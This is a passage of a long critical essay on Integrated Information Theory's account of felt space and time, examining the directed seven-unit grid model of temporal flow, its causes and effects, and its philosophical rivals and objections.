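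The delay line carries the notes along, while the links within the grid tend to hold each unit in its current state. This hold is fairly weak, as the probability that all seven units would keep their states is only about 9 per cent. The strong links do run in the direction the notes travel, though, and the derivation depends on this bias.

Under this rule, the links adjust to whatever state the grid is in. The preprint doesn't mention that this makes the probabilities in the table the same for every pattern of notes and pauses. The irreducible mechanisms, the units in their purviews and all the φ values are therefore the same too. Only the ON and OFF states specified by the purviews differ. This fits the observation that time flows in silence as it does in music. But it also means that a sudden note can't make its own moment stand out, whereas a bright patch in the undirected grid changed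 the strength of many relations. Comolatti and colleagues attribute the prominence of a sudden sound partly to interactions with mechanisms at higher and lower levels. They sketch these interactions but don't simulate them.

As with space, they did not calculate whether the grid is a complex. They assume that it is part of a larger one.

### Causes on one side, effects on the other

Seven units have 127 candidate mechanisms, and Comolatti and colleagues found that 79 are irreducible. This is the number of subsets that never skip more than one unit, the same rule that gave 133 out of 255 in the undirected grid. Tilting the weights of the links has changed where the mechanisms' causes and effects lie, but apparently not which mechanisms exist, since the links have the same reach in both grids.

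Unit D alone shows this most clearly. We can apply the formulas of IIT 4.0 to the published weights. D's strongest link goes to c. If D is in its actual state and noise replaces everything else, c keeps its state with probability 0.642, compared with 0.5 without D. The loss is 0.642 × log₂(0.642 / 0.5) ≈ 0.232 ibits. D's influence on its own next state gives a loss of only 0.105 ibits, so D's effect is c, its neighbour on the side of the then. By the same reasoning, its cause is e, its neighbour on the side of the now, again with a loss of 0.232 ibits. The cause and effect don't overlap.

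The effect of the pair bc could be b, c or both. With b and c in their actual states and a replaced by noise, b keeps its state with probability 0.711. The least disruptive cut removes b's link to itself, which lowers the probability to 0.642 and gives a loss of 0.103. If the purview were b and c together, the loss would be only 0.085, because the next state of c depends mostly on D, which is outside the mechanism. So the effect of bc is b. The corresponding calculation for the cause gives c, with a loss of 0.129. The integrated information of the distinction is the smaller of the cause and effect values, 0.103.

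For longer runs of units, away from the ends of the line, the pattern is simple. The cause leaves out the unit nearest the then, and the effect leaves out the unit nearest the now:

| Mechanism | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| bcDef | cDef | bcDe |
| cDef | Def | cDe |
| bcDe | cDe | bcD |
| cDe | De | cD |

The reason is the same as for the pair. The next state of f depends mostly on G, which is outside bcDef, so f drops out of the effect. The past state of b mostly influenced a, which is also outside, so b drops out of the cause. The cause and effect are therefore overlapping runs of units, each with one unit that the other lacks. Comolatti and colleagues report that in every distinction of the grid, each purview has at least one such unit, with causes shifted towards the now and effects towards the then. They treat this as the physical counterpart of directedness.

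The result doesn't depend on whether the now is drawn on the left or the right. Comolatti's doctoral thesis, *When lightning strikes the brain* (2024), uses the same weights with the now on the left, so the state reads AbcDefg. In that layout, bcDef has the cause bcDe and the effect cDef, the mirror image of the purviews above, and 79 mechanisms are again irreducible.

### How bcDef includes, connects and fuses

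In the directed grid, the direction of inclusion depends on which purview of the larger distinction contains both purviews of the smaller one. The distinction cDef has the purviews Def and cDe. Both lie within cDef, the cause purview of bcDef, but Def doesn't lie within its effect purview, bcDe, which lacks f. So bcDef includes cDef on its cause side, which is forward inclusion, towards the now. The distinction bcDe has the purviews cDe and bcD. Both lie within the effect purview of bcDef, but bcD doesn't lie within its cause purview, which lacks b. So bcDef includes bcDe on its effect side, which is backward inclusion, towards the then.

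The smaller distinction cDe has the purviews De and cD, which fit inside both the cause and the effect of bcDef. Therefore, cDe is inside bcDef but not on either side, as one would expect of a moment in the middle of a longer one.

The distinctions cDef and bcDe also overlap, but asymmetrically. The effect of cDef covers c, D and e, which make up the whole cause of bcDe. The effect of bcDe covers b, c and D, of which only D belongs to the cause of cDef. This asymmetry makes cDef the successor and bcDe the predecessor. They connect on cDe, which bcDe includes forward and cDef includes backward. Similarly, when two stretches of the melody share a shorter one, the shared stretch is at the end of the earlier stretch and the start of the later one.

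Fusion follows from the same four distinctions. The purviews of cDef and bcDe together cover b, c, D, e and f, and so do the two purviews of bcDef. The larger distinction therefore covers the two smaller ones and nothing else.

Comolatti and colleagues call a Φ-structure with these properties a flow. As with space, the match with experience holds for groups of distinctions. For example, the group for cDef lies entirely within the group included by bcDef's cause, but only partly within the group included by bcDef's effect. For most of the derivation, Comolatti and colleagues analyse only mechanisms made of adjacent units.

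This gives an order, but the order alone doesn't determine which end feels like now. People usually say that a cause comes before its effect, but here the cause purview lies on the side that is supposed to feel latest, and the effect purview on the side that is supposed to feel past. Comolatti and colleagues explain this by saying that what is experienced in the now flows towards the then, as a cause leads to its effect. That reading is natural, but it is a further step, because someone could accept the same asymmetry and read it the other way.

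The direction of the strong links also has to match the delay line. Suppose the links ran from a towards G while sounds still entered at the G end. The Φ-structure would be a mirror image, with its causes on the side of a, and the delay line couldn't correct this because it lies outside the complex. On this account, the latest note would feel as if it had gone by longest ago, and the listener would hear the melody backwards. Comolatti and colleagues expect felt order to match the order of events in a brain that is well adapted to its environment. This amounts to expecting development or learning to align the strong links with the delay line.

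### What the lean changes

In the undirected grid, the two purviews of CDE coincided, so any overlap with another distinction was the same on both sides, and neither distinction could count as the earlier one. This gives an extension. In the directed grid, the purviews are shifted against each other, so each overlap has an order, which gives a flow. The same three relations (inclusion, connection and fusion) link the parts of both.

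Comolatti and colleagues also match the wiring to the number of dimensions in the experience. They assign undirected two- or three-dimensional grids to space and directed lines, which have one dimension, to time. They expect the brain to have many such lines side by side and linked to each other, for example one for each band of sound frequencies. The seven-unit model covers a single line without those links.

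Besides direction, the two models differ in length, activation rule and the strength of self-links relative to lateral links, so the comparison isn't controlled. A unit in the undirected grid influences itself four times as strongly as it influences either neighbour. In the directed grid, its link to one neighbour is twice as strong as its link to itself. If the self-link instead had weight 0.6 and the strong lateral link 0.3, D's cause and effect would both be D, even though the links on one side would still be stronger. The pair bc would still have its cause in c and its effect in b, so the structure would mix the two kinds of distinction. Stronger links on one side therefore make a grid directed in the broad sense, but they don't guarantee that every distinction is directed.

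The preprint on time also has no scrambled network as a control, and it doesn't report how many of the 79 distinctions satisfy each property. It shows the pattern around examples such as bcDef. Comolatti and colleagues state that the pattern holds throughout the structure, but they present less evidence for this than there was for space.

### Duration, interval, now and next

The region, location, size, boundary and distance of a spot all have counterparts in time. The period a moment covers is the set of moments it includes, and its temporal location is the set of moments that include it. Its boundary consists of its shortest predecessor and its shortest successor.

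Comolatti and colleagues define a moment's duration as the number of instants it includes, and in the grid they count the smallest distinctions as instants. If we take adjacent pairs as the smallest, cDe includes cD and De, so it lasts two instants. bcDef includes bc, cD, De and ef, so it lasts four. Each additional unit adds one instant, so duration grows in more even steps than size did under the definition used for space.

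An interval is the shortest moment that connects to both of two other moments. This measure improves on the distance between spots, which grew with the size of the spots. An interval only has to overlap the two moments it joins, so the pause between two long notes can count as equal to the same pause between two shorter ones, as long as none of the notes is as short as an instant.

People usually feel located at the now. A sound appears there suddenly and at its most vivid, and people feel that they act from there. The seven-unit grid doesn't explain this. The single-unit distinctions at the two ends have a φ of about 0.11 for G and 0.10 for a, less than half of D's 0.23, because each end unit has only one neighbour. The grid on its own would therefore make both ends weaker than the middle. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that the now end has denser links to higher-level areas that eventually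 drive action. Denser links would add many relations there, and in IIT the number and strength of relations determine how salient something feels. This is plausible, but the denser links are added to the model, not derived from it.

Comolatti and colleagues treat anticipation in a similar way. Someone who knows the symphony may faintly feel the next note before it sounds. They propose a second directed grid at a higher level of the auditory system, whose units extend past the now of the lower grid. Imagining or expecting the next note would activate those extra units without input from the ear. The experienced present would then run from the then through the now to the "next". Since people don't always have this feeling, they leave it out of the basic structure, and they haven't unfolded a grid that includes it.

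### How long a present the grid can hold

The state of a unit in this model covers an interval of clock time, which Comolatti and colleagues put at about 30 milliseconds. They call it a macro state. Each unit along the line holds what arrived one interval earlier than its neighbour's content, so the grid as a whole holds a trace of

7 × 30 ms = 210 ms

All of this trace is present in a single macro state. (Whether a state that lasts 30 milliseconds can be felt as lasting longer is a separate dispute.)

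The figure of 30 milliseconds comes from experiments that measure how close together two stimuli must be before people perceive them as simultaneous, and how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady. The results range from 10 to 60 milliseconds, depending on the method. IIT, however, requires the interval to be calculated. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for this calculation in systems made of larger units. Comolatti and colleagues predict that the result would be close to the length of a felt instant, but for now the 30 milliseconds is an assumption.

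They chose 210 milliseconds only for convenience, and most estimates of the experienced present are longer. The number of units needed is the length of the present divided by 30 milliseconds:

| Length of the present | Units needed |
|---|---|
| 210 ms, the model | 7 |
| 300 ms, among the shortest estimates | 10 |
| 750 ms, from briefly flashed stimuli | 25 |
| 1 second | about 33 |
| 3 seconds | 100 |
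| 12 seconds, William James's upper estimate | 400 |

The estimates differ so much partly because they rest on different criteria. The three-second figure comes from tasks such as hearing a rhythm in a series of identical beats. The commentary *Physical time within human time* questions it and favours one second, probably less, as the span over which a person directly experiences change. *Time consciousness* holds that the experience of time extends over multiple seconds, not just a few hundred milliseconds. It also describes the brain's short, discrete "functional moments" as nonconscious, whereas in the directed grid the shortest intervals correspond to felt instants.

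A three-second present therefore needs about 100 units in a line, though the number could range from 50, if an instant lasts 60 milliseconds, to 300, if it lasts 10. A hundred neurons is a modest number for a brain. Comolatti and colleagues predict that, other things being equal, the length of the present is proportional to the number of units in the grid.

But the longest moments would be extremely weak compared with the instants. With the published weights, a unit keeps its state with probability 0.731 at best, and the probability for a purview is the product over its units. A mechanism of 100 adjacent units needs a purview of at least 50 units, because each unit has only three inputs and the purview has to link all 100 together. The product is then at most 0.731⁵⁰, or about 0.00000016. The moment that covers the whole present would still exist, but the φ of its distinction would be well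 below a millionth of an ibit. With links strong enough for each unit to keep its state with probability 0.95, the same product would be about 0.08.

The neat shift between causes and effects may not hold at this length either. With the published weights, in runs of more than about a dozen units, a purview made of every second unit gives a larger loss on the effect side than the shifted run does. Determining how this affects directedness would require a new calculation. An exhaustive one is infeasible, because the rule about skipped units gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ irreducible mechanisms for a line of 100 units.

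## Whether a momentary state can contain felt duration

Even if a longer grid with stronger links could hold a trace of several seconds, the whole trace would be contained in a single state that lasts about 30 milliseconds. Comolatti and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that "time is a structure, not a process". On their account, a listener hears four notes as a succession because of how the distinctions in the current state overlap, and this experience doesn't have to last as long as the notes did. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, likewise use "an experience" to mean the shortest snapshot of what someone is conscious of.

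Both papers rely on William James's distinction between a succession of feelings and a feeling of succession. If four people each heard one note of a melody in turn, there would be four feelings in succession, but nobody would hear the melody. A succession of feelings is therefore not enough to produce a feeling of succession. The dispute is about whether it is necessary, or whether one brief state could contain the feeling of succession by itself.

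In *do or do not there is no be*, a blogger argues that IIT can't dismiss process, because without intervening on a system and waiting for the result there would be no TPM. Filling in the TPM does require this, but a thing can have a property at one time even if measuring it takes longer. A glass is fragile now, although one would have to strike it to find out. IIT likewise treats causes and effects as powers that the system has in its current state.

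A pattern without such powers would not be enough for felt duration. A printed score has all its notes at once, but its marks don't affect each other, and only someone who can read it sees the order of the notes. Comolatti and colleagues similarly argue that delay lines represent time only for an observer who already knows what time feels like. In their account, the causal links within the grid make the order exist for the system itself.

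### Three models of temporal experience

Barry Dainton's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three kinds of explanation for how people can be aware of change. IIT has something in common with each.

| Model | How long one experience lasts | Does it contain a felt succession? |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematic | A moment | No |
| Retentional | A moment | Yes |
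| Extensional | As long as the stretch of time it presents | Yes |
| IIT | One state, about 30 ms | Yes |

The cinematic model treats experience as a series of still frames, like a film. In IIT, experiences are also brief and follow one another, but each one contains succession within it. *In search of lost time* (Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, 2022) places IIT under a variant of the cinematic model called the dynamic snapshot, in which a frame can represent motion much as a speedometer shows speed at an instant. However, a speedometer shows only one quantity, while the directed grid is supposed to hold several notes in order. A cinematic theorist could object that experience doesn't need to contain this order, since hearing the current note and remembering the earlier ones might explain everything a listener reports.

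Edmund Husserl's retentional model is closer to IIT. He held that each momentary perception of a melody includes an impression of the current note, retentions of the notes just past and protentions, or anticipations, of what is coming. A retained note is still present to the listener, but as just past. Comolatti and colleagues say that IIT captures this idea and adds the relations among the retained parts and a physical counterpart for them, which Husserl's followers leave out.

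Husserl would have reasons to object. He described retentions as continuously graded and called each momentary perception only the "nuclear phase of a continuity". The model grid, by contrast, has seven separate steps, and its single-unit distinctions are weaker at both ends than in the middle, so they don't fade steadily from now to then. Husserl also held that every perception includes anticipation, while Comolatti and colleagues treat it as an occasional addition.

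The extensional model, which Dainton has developed, treats experience as a process. A present that feels half a second long takes half a second to happen, and relations of succession bind its earlier and later parts into a whole. IIT agrees that such relations give time its flow, but places all of them in one state. Comolatti and colleagues find it unclear how parts of an experience that occur at different clock times could physically overlap. They also object that extensional theorists offer no physical counterpart for the relations. That goes too far, because Piper made a physical proposal in 2019. As Singhal and colleagues describe it, this extensional theory explains continuity by sustained coordination between brain rhythms of different frequencies, though such coordination wouldn't count as a causal relation in IIT's sense.

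An extensional theorist can also question whether direction amounts to flow. The alphabet and a family tree both have a direction, but neither seems to flow. The directed grid has an asymmetry between causes and effects, but everything in it exists at once. Inferring a feeling of passage from that asymmetry depends on IIT's claim that the structure and the experience are identical. Someone who doubts that claim can accept every calculation in the model and conclude only that the grid encodes an order.

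Some experiments seem to favour IIT here. A later stimulus can change how people experience an earlier one, which is hard to explain if the earlier part of the experience is already over. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that connections from higher-level areas could alter units near the "then" end of the grid, so that the current state contains a revised version of the past. But if every state of the grid is an experience, the person must already have experienced the original version in earlier states. This is a difficulty for IIT too, because it implies that people have these experiences but keep no record of them.

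### The case that IIT neglects time

Singhal and colleagues begin by arguing that if an experience shares any property with the structure underlying it, that property should be time. An experience of something lasting seems itself to last, whereas nothing in the brain has to be red for someone to experience red, and the brain structure behind hunger isn't itself hungry. One could dismiss this argument under most theories, but not under one that identifies experience with structure.

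Singhal and colleagues mainly criticize a 2015 footnote by Tononi and Christof Koch, which describes the stream of consciousness as "seemingly continuous" but made up of separate snapshots in non-overlapping windows of time. They object that this makes continuity an illusion. Even an illusion of continuity is part of how experience feels, they argue, so an identity theory has to account for it in the structure, and a series of separate, unconnected structures isn't continuous. They conclude that IIT's proponents must give up the identity for time, give up the claim to put experience first, or add an axiom about time, unless they can show that the criticism is mistaken.

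They propose an axiom that experience always occurs as a temporal whole, which is extended, continuous and has an asymmetric direction. They add that IIT's existing axioms already presuppose a "now". The versions they examined included the claims that consciousness exists "here and now" and that an experience flows at a particular speed. Neither phrase remains in the axioms of IIT 4.0, as Barrett and colleagues list them. The new wording avoids the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that an experience without a now is possible.

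### What the directed grid answers

*In search of lost time*, the critique by Singhal and colleagues, predates the directed-grid model, which addresses several of its points. The critique objects that IIT has no temporal structure within a now. The grid's directed moments supply that structure. The critique also contrasts IIT's windows of roughly 100 milliseconds with estimates of the felt present that run to about 12 seconds. The model separates these two quantities, and the critique itself notes that the time it takes to become conscious of something differs from the length of the moment perceived.

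The objection about multiple timescales is only partly answered. Understanding speech involves both locating a sound from timing differences of a millisecond or two and following a tone of voice over a couple of seconds. Singhal and colleagues infer that, because IIT ties each experience to one timescale, a listener would have to go through these features one after another. In the directed grid, however, moments of different lengths coexist in one state. That state doesn't need to include the shortest intervals. Comolatti and colleagues point out that brainstem neurons use tiny timing differences between the ears to locate sounds, and nobody experiences those differences as time. *Time consciousness* also warns against confusing the experience of time with the timing of the brain's operations.

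A melody discussed by the philosopher Rick Grush is harder to explain. It repeats the same five notes in three consecutive bars, but the third bar sounds different because of the two before it. Either the present must be long enough to include all three bars, or something in the current state must carry the effect of the earlier ones. Comolatti and colleagues expect units at higher levels of the auditory system to learn patterns that span longer periods. That might work, but nobody has unfolded a grid with such units to see whether the third bar would produce a different structure.

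Singhal and colleagues also describe three beats separated by bursts of noise. The listener hears the beats as a series of their own despite the noise between them. If the whole sequence fits into one present, the grid can hold all of it in order, but a single line can't group the beats apart from the noise. The parallel lines that Comolatti and colleagues propose for different sound frequencies might separate the two. Again, this is a sketch, and it wouldn't help with a sequence longer than the present.

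### From one experience to the next

Only the objection about continuity remains. IIT can partly answer it, because successive experiences can share most of their content even if they share no clock time. When the delay line moves by one place, six of the seven intervals in the grid's trace carry over to the next state, so a note can seem to recede smoothly through seven states.

But the similarity between two states isn't a relation in IIT's sense, because relations hold only within one Φ-structure. By the time the second structure exists, the first is gone. Only an outside observer who compares the two can see that six intervals match, and Comolatti and colleagues object to this kind of external standpoint in the extensional model. By IIT's own standard, then, nothing connects one experience to the next from the inside. A defender can say that the feeling of an unbroken stream is part of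 the content of the present experience. This is consistent, but it makes the stream only "seemingly continuous", as in the 2015 account.

IIT's proponents and commentators also don't agree on when one experience ends and another begins:

- Tononi and Koch gave successive experiences separate windows, so that the same mechanisms wouldn't do the same causal work twice. With windows of 30 milliseconds, there would be about 33 experiences per second.
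- Comolatti and colleagues say that, in principle, a new structure arises at every "tick" of clock time, which they put at perhaps a picosecond. About 30 billion ticks fit into 30 milliseconds, so the windows would overlap almost completely. They add that neighbouring structures would be identical or nearly so.
- Barrett and colleagues say that the windows of distinct experiences never overlap. They also say that a grid whose units stay inactive has an experience when someone first assembles it and then no further ones, which suggests counting by changes of state.

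Windows that slide forward by a picosecond come much closer to a continuous stream than separate windows do, but they bring back the problem of double causation that Tononi and Koch wanted to avoid. Until proponents of IIT settle whether the windows slide or are separate, their answer to Singhal and colleagues is incomplete.

Publications since the journal version of the time paper have done little to settle this. Grasso and colleagues restate that an experience isn't a process in clock time, which is the claim in dispute. Barrett and colleagues call the explanation of temporal flow a notable achievement and separately refer readers to Singhal and colleagues on how further axioms might help, but they don't weigh one against the other. The preprint by Comolatti and colleagues cites Singhal and colleagues as agreeing that flow needs a physical explanation, but doesn't go through their objections.

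### Reversing the delay line

A thought experiment shows how far the account separates felt order from the order of events. It is an inference from the published model, not a result that Comolatti and colleagues report. Leave the grid and all its links as they are, but turn the delay line round, so that sounds enter at the a end and move towards G. Then play two brief sounds, the second three steps after the first. Capital letters again mark the units that are ON:

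| Step | Usual delay line | Reversed delay line |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the first sound arrives | abcdefG | Abcdefg |
| 3, the second sound arrives | abcDefG | AbcDefg |
| 6 | AbcDefg | abcDefG |

At step 3, the usual listener experiences the second sound at the now and the first further back. The reversed listener experiences the second sound at the far end of the then, while the first seems more recent. The order stays reversed for as long as both sounds are present.

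The direction of flow, however, doesn't change, because it depends on the links within the grid, which are the same as before. The reversed listener therefore doesn't feel time running backwards. Each experience flows as usual, but with the sounds in the wrong places.

The series of experiences looks strange from outside. Each sound first appears as something about to fade into the past, seems more recent in every following state and vanishes just after it reaches the now. But the listener couldn't notice this from any single state. The usual grid at step 3 and the reversed grid at step 6 are both in the state abcDefG, and their input rows also match. According to IIT, the two listeners have the same experience at those times, although the sound at the now is the second sound for the usual listener and the first for the reversed one. The reversed listener could discover the difference only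 through a memory of earlier experiences or some other clue, such as always reacting six steps late because actions start from the now.

On the extensional model, felt order comes from the order in which parts of an experience occur, so reversing a row of inputs needn't reverse the melody, provided that each sound still enters experience when it arrives. A follower of Husserl would find the reversed grid puzzling because it seems to retain a sound that the listener has never heard as present. IIT can accept both the reversed melody and the retained sound, but then nothing about a succession of experiences makes the felt order correct.

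### Timeless experience

IIT classes flow as an accidental property of experience, not an essential one, meaning that some experiences lack it. Comolatti and colleagues support this with reports of "pure presence" in deep meditation and of timelessness under psychedelic drugs. In 2015, Tononi similarly doubted that change should be an axiom, because timeless experiences can occur, at least "for a short time". A timeless experience can have a duration if it lasts for some clock time without containing any felt time.

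Singhal and colleagues think meditators' reports of timeless states are too unsettled to rule out an axiom of time. People who describe such states as timeless also describe them as having no perspective, no parts and no content. If the reports count against an axiom of time, they should also count against composition, which IIT treats as essential. Barrett and colleagues explain that IIT allows an experience to have a single component, but not to have none. Defenders of IIT therefore have to trust what meditators say about time while reinterpreting what they say about content. They could try to avoid relying on the reports by arguing that a timeless experience is at least conceivable, but their opponents deny this too.

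Phillips, in *The significance of temporal experience*, calls experience "inescapably temporal". He means both that people experience a changing world and that experience itself unfolds in time. Reports from meditation are evidence about whether every experience presents change or succession, but they can't show that an experience takes up no time. Under IIT, each experience does take up a short interval of clock time, but felt time doesn't have to unfold along with the clock.

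The timelessness in these reports may also be incomplete. Singhal and colleagues cite the philosopher Jennifer Windt's suggestion that people in such states lose the sense of events following one another but still experience a now with some duration. That would be a problem for the directed-grid account. In IIT, a one-dimensional grid without direction corresponds to felt space, so the theory has no obvious way to account for an experience of duration without direction.

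## What the two derivations assume

Both derivations start with a description of an experience, use a small network as a model, calculate the network's Φ-structure and identify that structure with how the experience feels. Each step relies on assumptions that the calculation can't test.

### The description of the experience

Both derivations assume that introspection finds the properties that make space feel extended and time feel flowing, and misses none that matter. Ellia and colleagues say their account of space holds only if the properties they list capture what is specific to extendedness. Leaving out an important property would make the comparison with a substrate too lenient, because the substrate could match the list without matching the experience, while including a property that doesn't belong would make the comparison too strict.

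Ellia and colleagues support the list with an argument about distance. Someone who sees five ovals on a dark screen sees ten distances between them, and each oval's distance from the edges, but can't report them all after a brief flash. They argue that nobody could see two ovals as far apart without also experiencing the spots in between, and that without those spots the distance would collapse. This gives a reason to believe in unattended spots without having to attend to them. However, it assumes that a felt distance is made up of the stretch between its ends. A viewer might instead experience "far apart" as a simple magnitude, as people hear one sound as louder than another without hearing all the loudnesses in between.

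In *We need to explain subjective experience*, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) argue that a few IIT theorists drew up the list from their own introspection and never validated it. They recommend interviewing many people, perhaps hundreds, with methods designed to draw out detailed descriptions of an experience, and keeping only what the descriptions have in common. They expect such interviews to reveal aspects of spatial experience that the list omits, but say this work is still forthcoming. Interviews could reveal omissions, but they are less likely to settle whether a blank canvas contains countless spots, because people can describe only the spots they notice.

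Haun and Tononi acknowledge that their account omits depth and the feeling that space has a centre from which one looks out. They suggest that this feeling could come from grids for the space of the body that have many relations to the middle of visual space, but they don't model this. Depth may be the more serious omission. Gangloff (2022), in *On the constitution of the concept of space*, observes that someone lying down and looking at a plain blue sky can't tell how far away it is. Haun and Tononi base their description on the sky and a blank canvas, so they start from experiences with unusually little depth. If depth is essential to the feeling of being in a space, the grid explains the feel of a flat expanse but not of the surroundings people normally find themselves in.

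Even if the list is right, we can check it by introspection only for groups of distinctions. We can't separate distinctions with gaps, such as CE and DF, from the unbroken runs around them. We therefore can't tell by introspection whether a substrate has all 133 distinctions or only the 36 unbroken runs, although under IIT the two experiences would differ.

### The model and its links

Haun and Tononi don't list the other weights and activation rules they tried, or the resulting counts, so a reader can't tell how much the weights could change without changing the structure. The weights matter in the directed grid because, as the earlier calculation showed, making the self-link stronger than the strong lateral link puts D's cause and effect in the same place.

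The directed grid also needs links that change fast. Under its activation rule, a link acts as excitatory when its two units are in the same state and inhibitory when they are in different states, so some links have to switch whenever a note moves along the line. Comolatti and colleagues assume that short-term plasticity does this, which would have to happen in less than about 30 milliseconds.

Suppose instead that the links had the same weights but were always excitatory. In the state abcDefG, D is ON, which would make c more likely to turn ON, so D's effect would be "c is ON". Unit b is OFF, so its cause would be "c is OFF". No relation could link these two purviews, because they include the same unit in opposite states. In the published model, both purviews specify that c is OFF, so the relation exists.

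In complete silence, all the units are OFF, so the two kinds of link would give the same result. With ordinary excitatory links, the flow would keep its relations in silence but lose some wherever a note begins or ends. Comolatti and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their weights and IIT's definition of a relation. Their account of a melody therefore depends on fast plasticity much more than their account of silence does.

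### The rest of the complex

Neither derivation shows that its grid is a complex or belongs to one. Comolatti and colleagues assume that their grid is part of a larger complex, while Haun and Tononi say that their line could stand alone or form part of a larger two-dimensional grid. If a grid didn't belong to any complex, its Φ-structure wouldn't correspond to any experience.

Belonging to a complex creates a different problem, because the other units can change the grid's own distinctions. IIT gives each mechanism only its strongest cause and its strongest effect. If unit D of the directed grid had a larger effect on a unit in a higher-level area than on c, that unit would replace c as D's effect, and the effect would no longer lie on the side of the then. Comolatti and colleagues propose dense links between the now end and higher-level areas. If these links were strong enough, they could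 remove the directedness of the moments nearest the now.

In the undirected grid, the single units are fairly safe from this, because few outside links could match their strong links to themselves. The larger distinctions are much more vulnerable. The effect of CD is only 0.081, and a unit in a higher area that responds to C and D together could easily exceed it. Haun and Tononi describe much of the back of the cortex as a stack of grids whose connections converge in this way from one level to the next. They haven't unfolded such a stack, so it is unknown whether its levels would still specify extensions.

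### The distinctions and relations left out

IIT identifies an experience with the whole Φ-structure, so every distinction should correspond to something in the experience. Comolatti and colleagues concentrate on the mechanisms made of adjacent units, but these are only 28 of the 79 irreducible mechanisms, and the other 51 have gaps between their units.

The gaps turn out to matter. Take the pair bD, which skips c. Its members have only one target in common, which is c, and only one source in common, which is also c. With the published weights and the formulas of IIT 4.0, adding any other unit to either purview lowers its value:

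| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | φ_d in ibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | e | c | 0.232 |
| bc | c | b | 0.103 |
| bD | c | c | 0.033 |

The cause and effect of the pair bD are the same unit, so the pair overlaps itself completely, like a spot in the undirected grid. The same is true of ac, ce, Df and eG. At least five of the 79 distinctions are therefore not directed. Comolatti and colleagues don't report this, and they write that each purview always includes a unit that the other lacks. That appears to hold for unbroken runs but not for the whole structure.

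These five distinctions are weak, and introspection couldn't single them out. One could also argue that only the unbroken runs correspond to moments, but IIT's proponents would still have to explain what the remaining distinctions contribute to the experience, since they are part of the structure too. Alternatively, proponents could drop the claim that every moment points away from itself and require only that moments have an order. The undirected pairs would then be less of a problem, but the theory would lose one of the four properties that Comolatti and colleagues call necessary for flow.

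They also cover only relations between two distinctions, and mainly overlaps between two purviews at a time. This is enough to establish the pattern, because the properties of flow concern such pairs, but it omits most of the structure. In the six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, the 27 distinctions form 351 pairs but have more than 1.5 million relations. If the directed grid is at all similar, the comparison leaves out nearly everything that IIT identifies with the experience.

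The two derivations also use different versions of IIT's measures. In both versions, a relation requires purviews to overlap over the same units in the same state, so the pattern of overlaps in the all-OFF grid should stay largely the same if recalculated. The strengths of distinctions and relations are less certain to stay the same, and Haun and Tononi's results on bright patches and attention depend mainly on these strengths. IIT 4.0 also discards any distinction whose purviews are inconsistent with the cause or effect of the complex as a whole. Haun and Tononi didn't apply this rule, which could remove some distinctions when part of the grid is ON. Comolatti and colleagues redraw the undirected case for comparison but don't give new counts for it.

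### What set theory supplies by itself

Some of the agreement between grid and experience would hold for any line of objects, whatever they cause. The following argument appears in neither paper. Pages 3 to 5 and pages 4 to 6 of a book share pages 4 and 5, and together they cover pages 3 to 6. In general, if a run from i to j overlaps a run from k to l, with i ≤ k ≤ j ≤ l, then

- they share the run from k to j
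- together they cover the run from i to l.

Connection also requires that anything overlapping both runs overlap the part they share. On a line, this is automatic too. For example, any run that overlaps both pages 3 to 5 and pages 4 to 6 must include page 4 or page 5. So once a grid has a distinction for every unbroken run, and each distinction's purviews are its run, connection, fusion and inclusion follow without further calculation.

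The causal finding is that irreducible mechanisms mostly have such purviews. This isn't true of every network, since the purviews in the scrambled one didn't form runs of this kind. Haun and Tononi make a related point when they compare their account with mereology, the formal study of parts and wholes. In classical mereology, any things form a whole, so C and F together would count as a part of the line. In IIT, a part exists only if it has an irreducible cause and effect, and the pair CF has none.

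Still, the finding is less surprising than the long list of matching properties makes it seem. The links join only neighbouring units, so one would expect runs of neighbours to be irreducible. The calculation does add parts of intermediate size, since the wiring consists of eight units and seven pairs of neighbours, while the Φ-structure contains a distinction for each of the 36 runs.

The same division applies to time. If the seven units are numbered from 1 at the then to 7 at the now, a run from i to j, away from the ends of the line, has the cause i + 1 to j and the effect i to j − 1. The next smaller run on the side of the now, from i + 1 to j, has the cause i + 2 to j and the effect i + 1 to j − 1. Both lie within the larger run's cause, i + 1 to j, so the larger run forward-includes the smaller one. Backward inclusion, directed connection and directed fusion follow by similar arithmetic.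 The causal content of the derivation is therefore the one-unit shift between cause and effect, which the pair bD lacks and which may disappear in long runs.

This condition holds automatically on a line, but visual space isn't a line, and the condition can fail on a hexagonal grid. Each unit on the grid has six neighbours, and if we number them 1 to 6 in a ring, the patches 1-2-3 and 3-4-5 share only unit 3. The patch 5-6-1 overlaps both but doesn't include unit 3, so it violates the condition. Three round spots on a canvas also violate it if they overlap in pairs but leave a gap in the middle.

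Every contiguous patch of the hexagonal grid specifies a distinction, so if the purviews match the patches, the condition for connection used for the line can't hold for all of them. Felt space doesn't satisfy that condition either, so the mismatch isn't evidence against the grid. But the definition of connection needs loosening for two dimensions, for instance by considering only patches that overlap both of the others in the same place.

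### Whether only grids will do

The calculations show that some grids have most of the required structure, but not that every grid does or that only grids do. No theorem connects extensions or flows to a class of wirings.

A layout with links between neighbours isn't sufficient by itself, at least for time, because the result depends on the weights. It is even less clear whether a grid is necessary. The evidence that other networks fail is the scrambled network and some others that Haun and Tononi mention but don't show. There are about 5.8 trillion ways to place the line's 14 one-way lateral links among eight units, even before varying their weights. A few random choices from so many are weak evidence about networks with some other regular design.

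If other wirings also produce extensions, a brain area without a grid could still support the experience of space. Without a theorem, one has to calculate a network's Φ-structure to find out whether it produces extensions, and this is feasible only for very small networks.

### From the same structure to the same feeling

Gangloff doubts that a grid's Φ-structure would explain how space feels, even if it matched felt space in every respect. He argues that describing space through its regions resembles the mathematical definition of a topological space, which is a set with a collection of regions that obeys certain rules. In his view, such a definition characterises how a person locates objects in space, which is only one relation between a person and space. He adds that any collection of things can have a topology, since it can always be given the discrete topology, in which every subset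 counts as a region. Having a topology therefore can't be what makes something spatial.

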